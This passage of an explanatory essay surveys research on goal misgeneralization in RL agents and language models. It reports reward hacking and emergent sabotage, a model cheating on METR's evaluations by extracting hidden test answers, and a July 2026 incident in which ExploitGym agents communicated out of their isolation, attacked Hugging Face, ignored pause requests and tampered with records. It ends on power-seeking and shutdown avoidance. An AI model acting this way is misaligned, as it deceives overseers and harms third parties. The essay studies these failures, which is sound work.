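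There is stronger evidence that the number of steps matters. In one pair of mazes, Mini and colleagues kept the straight-line distances the same but lengthened the route to the cheese, and the mouse became far less likely to go for it. The mouse therefore takes the walls into account, not just how close the cheese is on the screen. However, this sensitivity to distance is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of reward against delay, because with the discount factor used in training, cheese 50 steps farther away is worth only about 5% less. An attraction to cheese that weakens with distance would explain it more naturally.

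### Editing the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for a representation of the target. They examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They picked out 11 channels by eye that were active where the cheese was.

To test what these channels do, they then ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place in both. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, at least at decision squares.

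A control in their appendix gives a weaker result. Here they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese channels, as expected. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place, so they must also carry other information. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicted. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions. The averages could also hide large changes at a few important squares, since the mouse has no real choice at most squares in a maze.

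In one experiment, researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in a channel that tracks the cheese to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and found its way along the corridors to the corresponding place in the maze, even though the network had never trained with such an edit.

The redirection was only partial. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was, per step, to follow the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after some wandering. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so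 the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

They also steered the mouse by adding or subtracting whole patterns of activations. They computed a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects.

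### Several goals, or attraction to what is near?

Mini and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. They describe the goals as redundant, since many channels track the same target, and as retargetable, since an edit can send the mouse elsewhere.

A more modest reading is that training taught the mouse to approach cheese when it is near and otherwise to head for the top right. On this reading, the 11 channels encode where the cheese is, not how much the mouse "wants" it, and editing one makes the mouse act as if it saw cheese where there is none. Moving a lamp redirects a moth, and a false signal in its optic nerve presumably would too, but neither would show that the moth has a goal.

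The cheese vector experiment supports this reading. In most of the examples that Mini and colleagues examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the original maze. This is roughly what we would expect if the vector hides cheese at a particular place, since a vector that weakened a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

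Changing the target inside a network shows that part of the network specifies a place and that other parts can find a route to it. The mouse is therefore more flexible than a list of fixed responses to particular scenes. But the test doesn't show that the network compares outcomes.

Moving the mouse to a different square is also a weak test of whether it has a goal. The network has no memory, so the mouse acts the same on a square whether it walked there or was placed there. Mini and colleagues plotted the mouse's preferred action on every square of a maze. The actions near the cheese led to it, and those elsewhere mostly led towards the top right, so a displaced mouse would usually recover. This rules out a memorized sequence of moves, but not a good reflex for each square.

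Because this mouse has no memory, it also can't pursue a goal in the sense of deciding to get the cheese and then sticking to that decision. It chooses again at every step, and it appears committed only because each step changes what it sees.

### A network that makes plans

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays the game well, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its training is model-free, meaning that it gets no simulator of the game to search through, but it has a memory and processes each position three times before it acts.

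In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network plans. Under their definition, a planning agent forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the activations for that one square, yet both did far better than probes that received the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

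The arrows also changed as the network kept computing. In one example, they first followed a blocked route, then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its eventual actions more closely. The agent also adapted its plans in levels unlike those in training, for example when walls appeared or disappeared partway through.

A probe can decode a plan that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used random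 patterns of about the same size.

| Success in 200 levels of each type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Changing a box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their success also varied a lot between random probes. But the trained patterns did better in every comparison, and a trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the entire altered route.

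### What happens when the interference stops

These interventions show that the plan causes the behavior, but not whether the agent would correct a bad plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained their own DRC network and altered its plans in difficult levels not designed for the purpose.

When the researchers tried to make a box move in a given direction, they succeeded 49.3% of the time. In the failures, the network seemed to resist changes that would have left a box stuck where it could never reach a target. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided an obvious dead end. In most cases, once they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network formed a better one and followed it.

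We would expect this kind of recovery from an agent with a goal, but we would not expect a fixed response to a cue to fail exactly where it does harm. Taufeeque and colleagues also offer another explanation, however. They edited the activations for only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still held the old plan, and the contradiction may have caused the network to malfunction or return to that plan. The recovery therefore suggests a goal, but the evidence would be clearer if they had replaced the whole plan.

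The network also gives up some reward to plan better. At the start of a level, it often walks in circles, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. While it circles, its plan changes 60% faster than at other times. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so six steps of circling are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by about six percentage points. The true threshold is somewhat lower because an agent that fails to finish keeps losing points. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it replaced some of the walking with standing still but delayed for the same total number of steps.

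Pacing looks like a detour the agent takes despite its drawbacks, as we would expect if it were pursuing a goal. It could also be a habit that training reinforced because it tended to come before success. But even as a habit, pacing would help only if the agent used the time to compute something.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in the same network. They found that 59 of its 96 channels each represent a direction, and they call these path channels. For example, if a "right" channel is active on a square, a box on that square will go right.

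The network starts short paths at the boxes and at the targets, then extends them one square at a time until they meet. The small filters that do this encode how each move changes a position, so they serve as part of a model of the game. When a path runs into a wall or other obstacle, negative activations from the obstacle spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative. When two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

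To check that the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased these channels' memory at every step, so the network had to recompute them from the current position. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained independently.

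They also used this understanding to extend the network's abilities. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where paths are short. When they multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This change would be unlikely to help a network that had only learned a collection of responses to familiar scenes.

### Is the planner pursuing a goal of its own?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a network that learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They cite its planning process and something like a learned value function, since activations in the path channels act as scores for moves. In 2024, some of the same researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They looked for a value attached to each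 plan and found none.

The later account narrows the gap, since partial paths do compete and the stronger one wins. But a path's strength is only loosely related to its quality. The training reward penalizes every step, so a good planner should prefer short routes, but the path channels do not record route length. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, which gives it a head start. The researchers used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent also has built-in biases, such as favoring down over right when two routes are equally good.

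So even this planner relies on something like a reflex for part of its apparent goal. A preference for short routes describes its behavior well in ordinary levels, but that preference comes from a race between paths, and someone can manipulate which path wins.

A bigger limitation for the question of proxy pursuit is that the Sokoban network pushes boxes onto targets, as its designers intended. The interventions changed its routes but not its destination. Langosco and colleagues' mice do pursue a proxy, but nobody has shown that they plan, as the Sokoban networks do. A next experiment could look for both in one network, for instance by training a Sokoban network with every target next to a distinctive wall, then moving the targets away from the wall and reading the network's plan.

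Planning may not require the DRC's memory and repeated computation. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a more ordinary network, and Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a ResNet's internal plan affects its actions. The CoinRun and maze agents use networks with similar components, so they could learn to plan too. But an agent has little to gain from planning in CoinRun, because moving right and reacting to obstacles already earns nearly all the reward. Ngo and colleagues had only hints from work such as Guez's when they called it an open question how far model-free policies plan towards goals, and the Sokoban studies have since answered that question for one game.

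### Does the difference matter?

Shah and colleagues cite Dennett's "intentional stance" as the inspiration for their definition. Under this stance, we can treat a system as having a goal whenever doing so predicts its behavior well. They count a model's behavior as consistent with a goal if we can view the model as doing that task well without further tuning, so the same behavior can be consistent with several goals.

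Classifying failures by behaviour is reasonable. If an agent runs skilfully past the coin, its designer has a problem however the network works internally. The label "proxy pursuit" also lets researchers compare agents without first reverse-engineering each one, which took years for Sokoban.

The two readings agree mostly in situations we have already tested. "It seeks the end of the level" and "it moves right" predicted the same behavior until somebody built a passable wall. Choosing between them therefore means judging which better predicts what the agent will do in the next unfamiliar situation, and even the intentional stance gives us a reason to care about the mechanism when knowing it improves those predictions.

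Suppose a designer knows the mouse is drawn to the corner and blocks its usual corridor, but the maze has another route there. A mouse acting on reflex would press against the barrier, so the fix would work, whereas one that planned its route to the corner would take the other route.

The goal and reflex readings also differ on what happens as an agent becomes more capable. Ngo and colleagues warn that better skills can make proxy pursuit worse, and give the example of a policy that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model could let such a policy reach the wrong outcome by routes it has never taken before. A CoinRun agent with a reflex will also run past more coins if it dies less often, but its behavior will be the same as before.

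If an agent plans, an overseer may be able to read the plan before the agent carries it out. In Sokoban, a probe can predict the direction of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy, which would leave time to intervene. An agent that only reacts to the current frame has no plan to read, so an overseer has to put it in a new situation, or simulate one, to find out what it will do there.

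## Do RL-trained language-model agents fail in the same two ways?

A language model can also serve as an RL policy. Its observation is the text it has received so far, and its action is the next piece of text, which may be an answer, a line of code or a command to another program. Developers call it an agent when it works in a loop, issuing a command and reading the result before choosing the next one. These agents sometimes break down and sometimes competently pursue the wrong goal, but the two failures are harder to tell apart than they were with a mouse in a maze.

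One reason is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text before any RL. The CoinRun agent could learn about coins and walls only by playing, whereas a language model starts RL already knowing what a test is, what cheating is and how programmers usually check answers. So it can learn a much more abstract proxy than a color or a corner, such as getting a pass from whatever program grades its work.

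Developers then train the model in several stages, and Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest that goals from an early stage can survive a later one. Language models also take instructions. The coin agent could not find out that its designers cared about the coin, but a language model can read what the user wants and still do something else.

The biggest difference is the reward. CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. Rewards for language models often come from software tests or from other models acting as judges, and an agent can exploit both. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library during training without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behavior.

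A model that looks for hidden answers because training rewarded it for finding them is specification gaming, since the reward was wrong. If the same model later looks for hidden answers where doing so earns no reward, it is pursuing something that correlated with reward in training. This looks like proxy pursuit, but proxy pursuit requires a correct training reward. Much of the evidence on language models comes from cases like this, which fit neither category.

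### Repeated mistakes and scattered ones

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that an AI could go wrong by narrowly pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no consistent goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, tried to measure which of these failures dominates by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether its mistakes repeat.

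The measure uses a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually average over models retrained from scratch. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and averaged over repeated attempts, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. For a set of questions, they divided the total variance by the total error.

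In a simple example, two models each answer two questions many times. Both questions have options A to D, and A is always correct. Under squared error, a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. The consistent model always answers A to one question and always B to the other. The scattered model answers A half the time on each question and otherwise picks evenly among B, C and D.

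| | Right answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scattered model | 50% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 |

Accuracy alone would not separate them. The scattered model stays below 1 because its average answer still puts half its weight on wrong options.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Two of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, GPQA on science and MMLU on general knowledge. In the third, SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real software problems. The researchers recorded which tests the agent's code passed on each attempt, so failing the same test every time adds to bias, while failing different tests adds to variance. They also used multiple-choice and open-ended questions about safety. The open-ended ones have no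 correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.

### Longer attempts, larger models

The clearest result comes from Hägele and colleagues, who grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that variance made up a larger share of the error in the groups with longer reasoning. In SWE-bench, variance's share of the error also rose with the number of actions.

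Difficulty can't fully explain this, even though models reason longer about harder questions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was much more scattered, although both halves were about equally accurate. Some other property of the questions might still be the whole explanation. If a short argument can support only one or two of the four options while a long one can support any of them, longer attempts would scatter more whichever model made them.

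Larger reasoning budgets had the opposite effect, making errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself is probably not the cause. When an attempt runs unusually long under an unchanged budget, the model may no longer be making progress.

The results for model size are weaker. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. Larger models made fewer errors on easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors became less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

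Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20 on some hard questions, and a larger model has 0.10 of each. The larger model has two thirds less error and half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 50%, up from 33% for the small model.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

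Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging eight answers from the scattered model in the table would therefore cut its error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.2. Experiments with o4-mini on GPQA, using up to 32 answers at a time, confirmed the pattern. An agent can't average over attempts in this way once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

All of this work dates from summer 2025, and developers have since produced much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes up below.

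### Does scatter mean that a model has no goal?

The paper came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic and originally called its measure "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that this name makes it easy to confuse a statistical ratio with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A co-author of the paper agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The co-author also said they had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another.

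This is a serious gap because proxy pursuit happens within an attempt. An agent that picked a different wrong target each time and reached it skilfully would count as highly incoherent. One commenter pointed out that an expert player might too, in a game where the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

Another commenter defended the measure, arguing that an agent can pursue a target for long only if it keeps track of it, and that an agent whose target changes between attempts is liable to lose it partway through an attempt too. That seems right for an agent that has to come up with its own target, but less convincing for one that takes its target from text it reads during the attempt, since that text stays in view until the attempt ends.

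The measure can also err in the other direction, because an agent can break down the same way every time. The Atari agents that scored 0 in Kangaroo once the monkeys were removed would register as pure bias, just like an agent that runs past the coin to the wall. Similarly, the smaller networks in the optimizer experiment stalled when they could no longer follow the correct path, which lowered their variance. RobertM argues that bias from a lack of ability is almost no evidence of what a highly capable model would pursue. The objection holds for these networks, because their training data contained only one objective and they had no proxy to learn.

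A larger problem is where the researchers measured. Suppose the CoinRun agent plays ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and gets it 95% of the time, dying at random in the rest. Scoring a coin as 1 and a miss as 0, with 1 as the target, gives

bias² = (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025

variance = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

error-incoherence = 0.0475 / 0.05 = 95%.

If the coin is instead on a ledge that the agent never touches on its way right, the agent misses it every time, so the variance is 0 and the error-incoherence is 0%. The network is the same in both cases. When the proxy and the intended objective require the same actions, the agent can fail only through lack of skill, and those failures tend to be inconsistent.

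RobertM makes this point about a model that deliberately hides its aims, which would look incoherent but friendly while anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this counts as bias, because the model consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct by the definition, but a test detects the bias only if it includes a situation where the model acts on its aims.

They also disagree about whether high incoherence is reassuring when errors are tiny. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is above 99%, and he asks why that should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, since any unwanted goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. He also thinks that measured trends predict the behavior of future systems better than thought experiments. But trends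 in wrong answers to science questions are evidence about future answers to such questions, and applying them to goals requires a further argument.

The thread does contain such an argument. If a model's skills carry over to new situations better than its goals do, it should fail competently and therefore consistently, as the coin agent does. Mostly scattered failures would then be some evidence that its skills don't carry over better than its goals. The reasoning is sound, but it needs failures from situations where a model could keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, and a chemistry question doesn't test that. The safety questions come closer, though a model's answer to a question about its own survival is weak evidence of what it would do.

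On model size, Sohl-Dickstein counts a robust link between intelligence and scattered errors in two of three settings. These are the optimizer experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. Neither involves a language model failing at a real task. RobertM adds that in a fourth model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues corrected their blog post about the paper, and they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". They call the effect of length their most robust finding, and it has held up better than the rest.

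### When the reward itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious fault in the reward. For cases that do, they divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

Here bias_mesa is how far the model's average behavior is from the training objective, and bias_spec is how far the training objective is from what the designers intended. Specification gaming falls under bias_spec, while proxy pursuit and any consistent lack of skill fall under bias_mesa.

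Suppose the designers want an answer of 10, a faulty reward is highest at 12, and the model's answers average 13. The total bias is 3, of which 1 comes from the model missing the reward's optimum and 2 from the faulty reward. If the answers averaged 10 instead, the two parts would be −2 and +2, and an evaluator would measure no bias even though the model had failed to learn its training objective. Separating the parts requires knowing exactly what the training reward favored, and outsiders seldom know that.

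The researchers expect bias_spec to become the main source of error in badly specified settings as models improve, because better training shrinks the other sources. They therefore advise more work on reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming in language models. Evidence of consistent cheating doesn't contradict their paper, because it concerns bias_spec, which they set aside.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when RL rewards cheating. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

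The cheating during training is specification gaming, because it took place on-distribution and the reward was wrong. The sabotage is harder to classify. It appeared in new settings and took skill, so it isn't breakdown. But sabotage had not accompanied reward in training, so it doesn't fit the definition of a proxy either.

In one of the remedies, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior went away. The rewarded actions were much the same, which suggests that the wider misbehavior came from what cheating had implied about the kind of model that does it. This explanation depends on associations the model learned from text, which have no counterpart in the coin or cheese experiments.

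Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This resembles the failure of the agents trained on 100,000 varied levels, because the safety training varied many things but not whether the model was chatting or working as an agent. The study doesn't show how often ordinary models misbehave this way, since the researchers chose vulnerable environments and taught the model the cheats in advance.

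### Cheating on a test of software skills

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came across cheating while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

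| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | — |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The spread shows how much of the model's score on long tasks depended on attempts that passed in unintended ways. Those attempts were competent, so they weren't cases of breakdown.

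It is unclear whether the tasks were off-distribution. They were presumably new to the model, but software tasks with hidden tests are common in RL training. The reward was probably faulty too, since OpenAI reports that the models involved in a later incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had found ways to game their tasks in training. The behavior therefore best fits specification gaming that the model carried over from training into a test. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends on both the model and the setup.

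Even with a perfect reward, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards would go together in every training task, as the coin and the end of the level did. Behavior in training would therefore not show which one a model pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) opens with the coin example and builds a test that separates the two for language models. The test gives a model opposing beliefs about what the grader prefers and checks whether its behavior follows. A model that pursues only the task should act the same way under both beliefs. The test is the closest equivalent to moving the coin for a language model, because it changes the suspected proxy and leaves the task alone. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that RL can increase reward-seeking during training.

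### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. The company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

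To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the agents involved had tasks that could not be solved that way. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They continued for days because they had read about the benchmark and expected its scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the flags they already had would have passed.

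Investigators disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls looking up solutions a primary driver. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the agents gave this reason most often in their written reasoning.

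METR's reading fits the behavior better. An agent pursuing only the answer would have stopped once it had the flag, but by OpenAI's own account many agents kept going, as an agent trying to pass an imagined scorer would. The cases where agents already held a correct flag therefore distinguished between the two goals, although nobody had planned them as a test.

The agents were partly off-distribution. OpenAI says the message board took them outside their usual training, in which agents communicate through an official tool. Their reasoning budgets were also sometimes far larger than in OpenAI's public products. But OpenAI found that agents had already probed their surroundings for unintended tools during training, that this had sometimes earned reward, and that it became more common over a training run for the main model in the attack. In rare cases, agents had also improvised ways to communicate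 during training.

So the training reward was wrong in some tasks, and the failure began as specification gaming. The behavior in July went beyond that, because it did not improve the agents' scores. They were competently trying to get past the checker, which had gone along with reward in training but no longer did. This is proxy pursuit, except that the training reward was faulty. The link to training rests on OpenAI's analysis of its own records, since METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose.

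A desire for a higher score doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to gather information for the others. Many of these had little to lose, because they had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own task and had taken on goals from other agents' messages. The game agents in the earlier experiments couldn't acquire new goals by reading.

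Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were the impossible ones, which no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the 898-task benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also joined more often when they had more room to reason. Hägele and colleagues found that longer attempts produce more scattered errors, while here they made one particular kind of misconduct more likely. Both can be true because a long attempt gives an agent more chances to get lost and to find a way round the rules.

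Error-incoherence would not help analyze these tasks. If an agent never solves a task properly, every attempt gets the same result, so all the error counts as bias. An agent that tried, failed and honestly gave up would get the same error-incoherence value as one that spent three days studying the scorer.

The evidence is also weaker than 700 independent observations would be, because the agents read each other's messages. Their agreement may show how easily a goal spreads more than how many agents would have arrived at it alone. The setting also mattered. In OpenAI's later tests on the same benchmark, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that customers get.

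The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. This is more than anyone had for the coin agent, but weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments, in which researchers altered a plan inside the network and watched the behavior change. METR had six days on site with over a thousand very long transcripts. It relied on AI agents for much of the analysis and describes them as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that it noted any omission important to its conclusions.

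Some agents also broke down during the incident. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and several apparently crashed their own machines while testing ways to tamper with their records. Those runs ended in failures of skill, while other agents kept working on the scorer.

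## What does this evidence imply for forecasts of AI risk?

A forecast of harm from AI failures depends on how often systems fail, what share of the failures are coherent (the system competently pursues a wrong objective), and how much worse a coherent failure is than a breakdown. Nobody has measured the share of coherent failures for a representative set of agents, so a forecaster has to try several values.

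As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the average breakdown does 1 unit of harm and the average coherent failure does k units. If a share p of failures are coherent, then

average harm per failure = (1 − p) + pk

share of harm from coherent failures = pk / ((1 − p) + pk).

If a coherent failure does 100 times the harm of a breakdown and 5% of failures are coherent, the average failure does 0.95 + 5 = 5.95 times the harm of a breakdown. Coherent failures cause 84% of the total harm (5 / 5.95). The table gives their share for other values.

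| Coherent share of failures | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Coherent failures do half the harm when p = 1 / (k + 1), which is about 9% for k = 10 and 1% for k = 100. If p is far below that point, breakdown does most of the harm and the values of p and k hardly matter, but if p is far above it, the average harm is roughly pk, so doubling either number roughly doubles the harm. This is hard to see in the table because the percentages level off near 100%. With k = 100, raising p from 5% to 10% moves the coherent share of harm only from 84% to 92%, but it raises the average harm from 5.95 to 10.9.

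Severity is harder to estimate than the share of coherent failures, because k, the average harm of a coherent failure relative to a breakdown, may depend on very rare events. Suppose that 9,999 out of 10,000 coherent failures do as much harm as a breakdown and one does a million times as much. Then k is about 101. A team could watch thousands of agents run harmlessly past a coin and still not know whether k was 1 or 100. k can also be below 1 where a breakdown is more harmful, as when a driving agent freezes on a motorway.

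Better skills can increase the harm even if agents become no more inclined to pursue proxies. Suppose an agent keeps its skills in a share c of runs after a change, and pursues a proxy in 5% of those runs. With k = 100:

| Runs in which the agent keeps its skills | Runs that fail | Coherent share of failures | Average harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 14.5% | 31% | 4.6 |
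| 99% | 6.0% | 83% | 5.0 |

From the top row to the bottom, failures drop by almost 90% while the harm rises by about two thirds. To keep the harm at 3.0, developers would have to reduce proxy pursuit from 5% to about 3% of the runs in which the agent keeps its skills. A falling failure rate is therefore weak evidence of falling risk when k is large.

### Why a competent failure can do more harm

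Langosco and colleagues cite a theorem when they argue that a competent agent can reach arbitrarily bad situations. The theorem, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), is about a robot that keeps increasing a proxy objective. The proxy includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to lower the omitted features to raise the others any further.

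Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With starting values chosen here for illustration, the system might go through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy score | Total value to the designers |
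|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the proxy helps at first and then does harm. The loss is small here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value ends up below any given level if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The result holds for every incomplete proxy and every starting point, provided that, for every level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or bad.

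The theorem is about proxies that people specify, but the mathematics would be the same for a learned proxy. It requires a robot that increases its proxy as much as possible. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit the theorem well, because it has nothing more to gain once it reaches the wall, and running right doesn't use up anything people value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by having the robot leave the omitted features unchanged or by continuing to update its objective. Updating guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the objective, and doesn't hinder the updates. The objective must also always cover what people currently care about most. So the severity of a coherent failure depends heavily on whether people can correct the agent in time.

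### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

Langosco and colleagues worry that advanced systems would not let people correct them. Gaining power, deceiving operators and avoiding shutdown are useful for many goals, so a system with a wrong goal may do these things to achieve it. The researchers think this could lead to human disempowerment.

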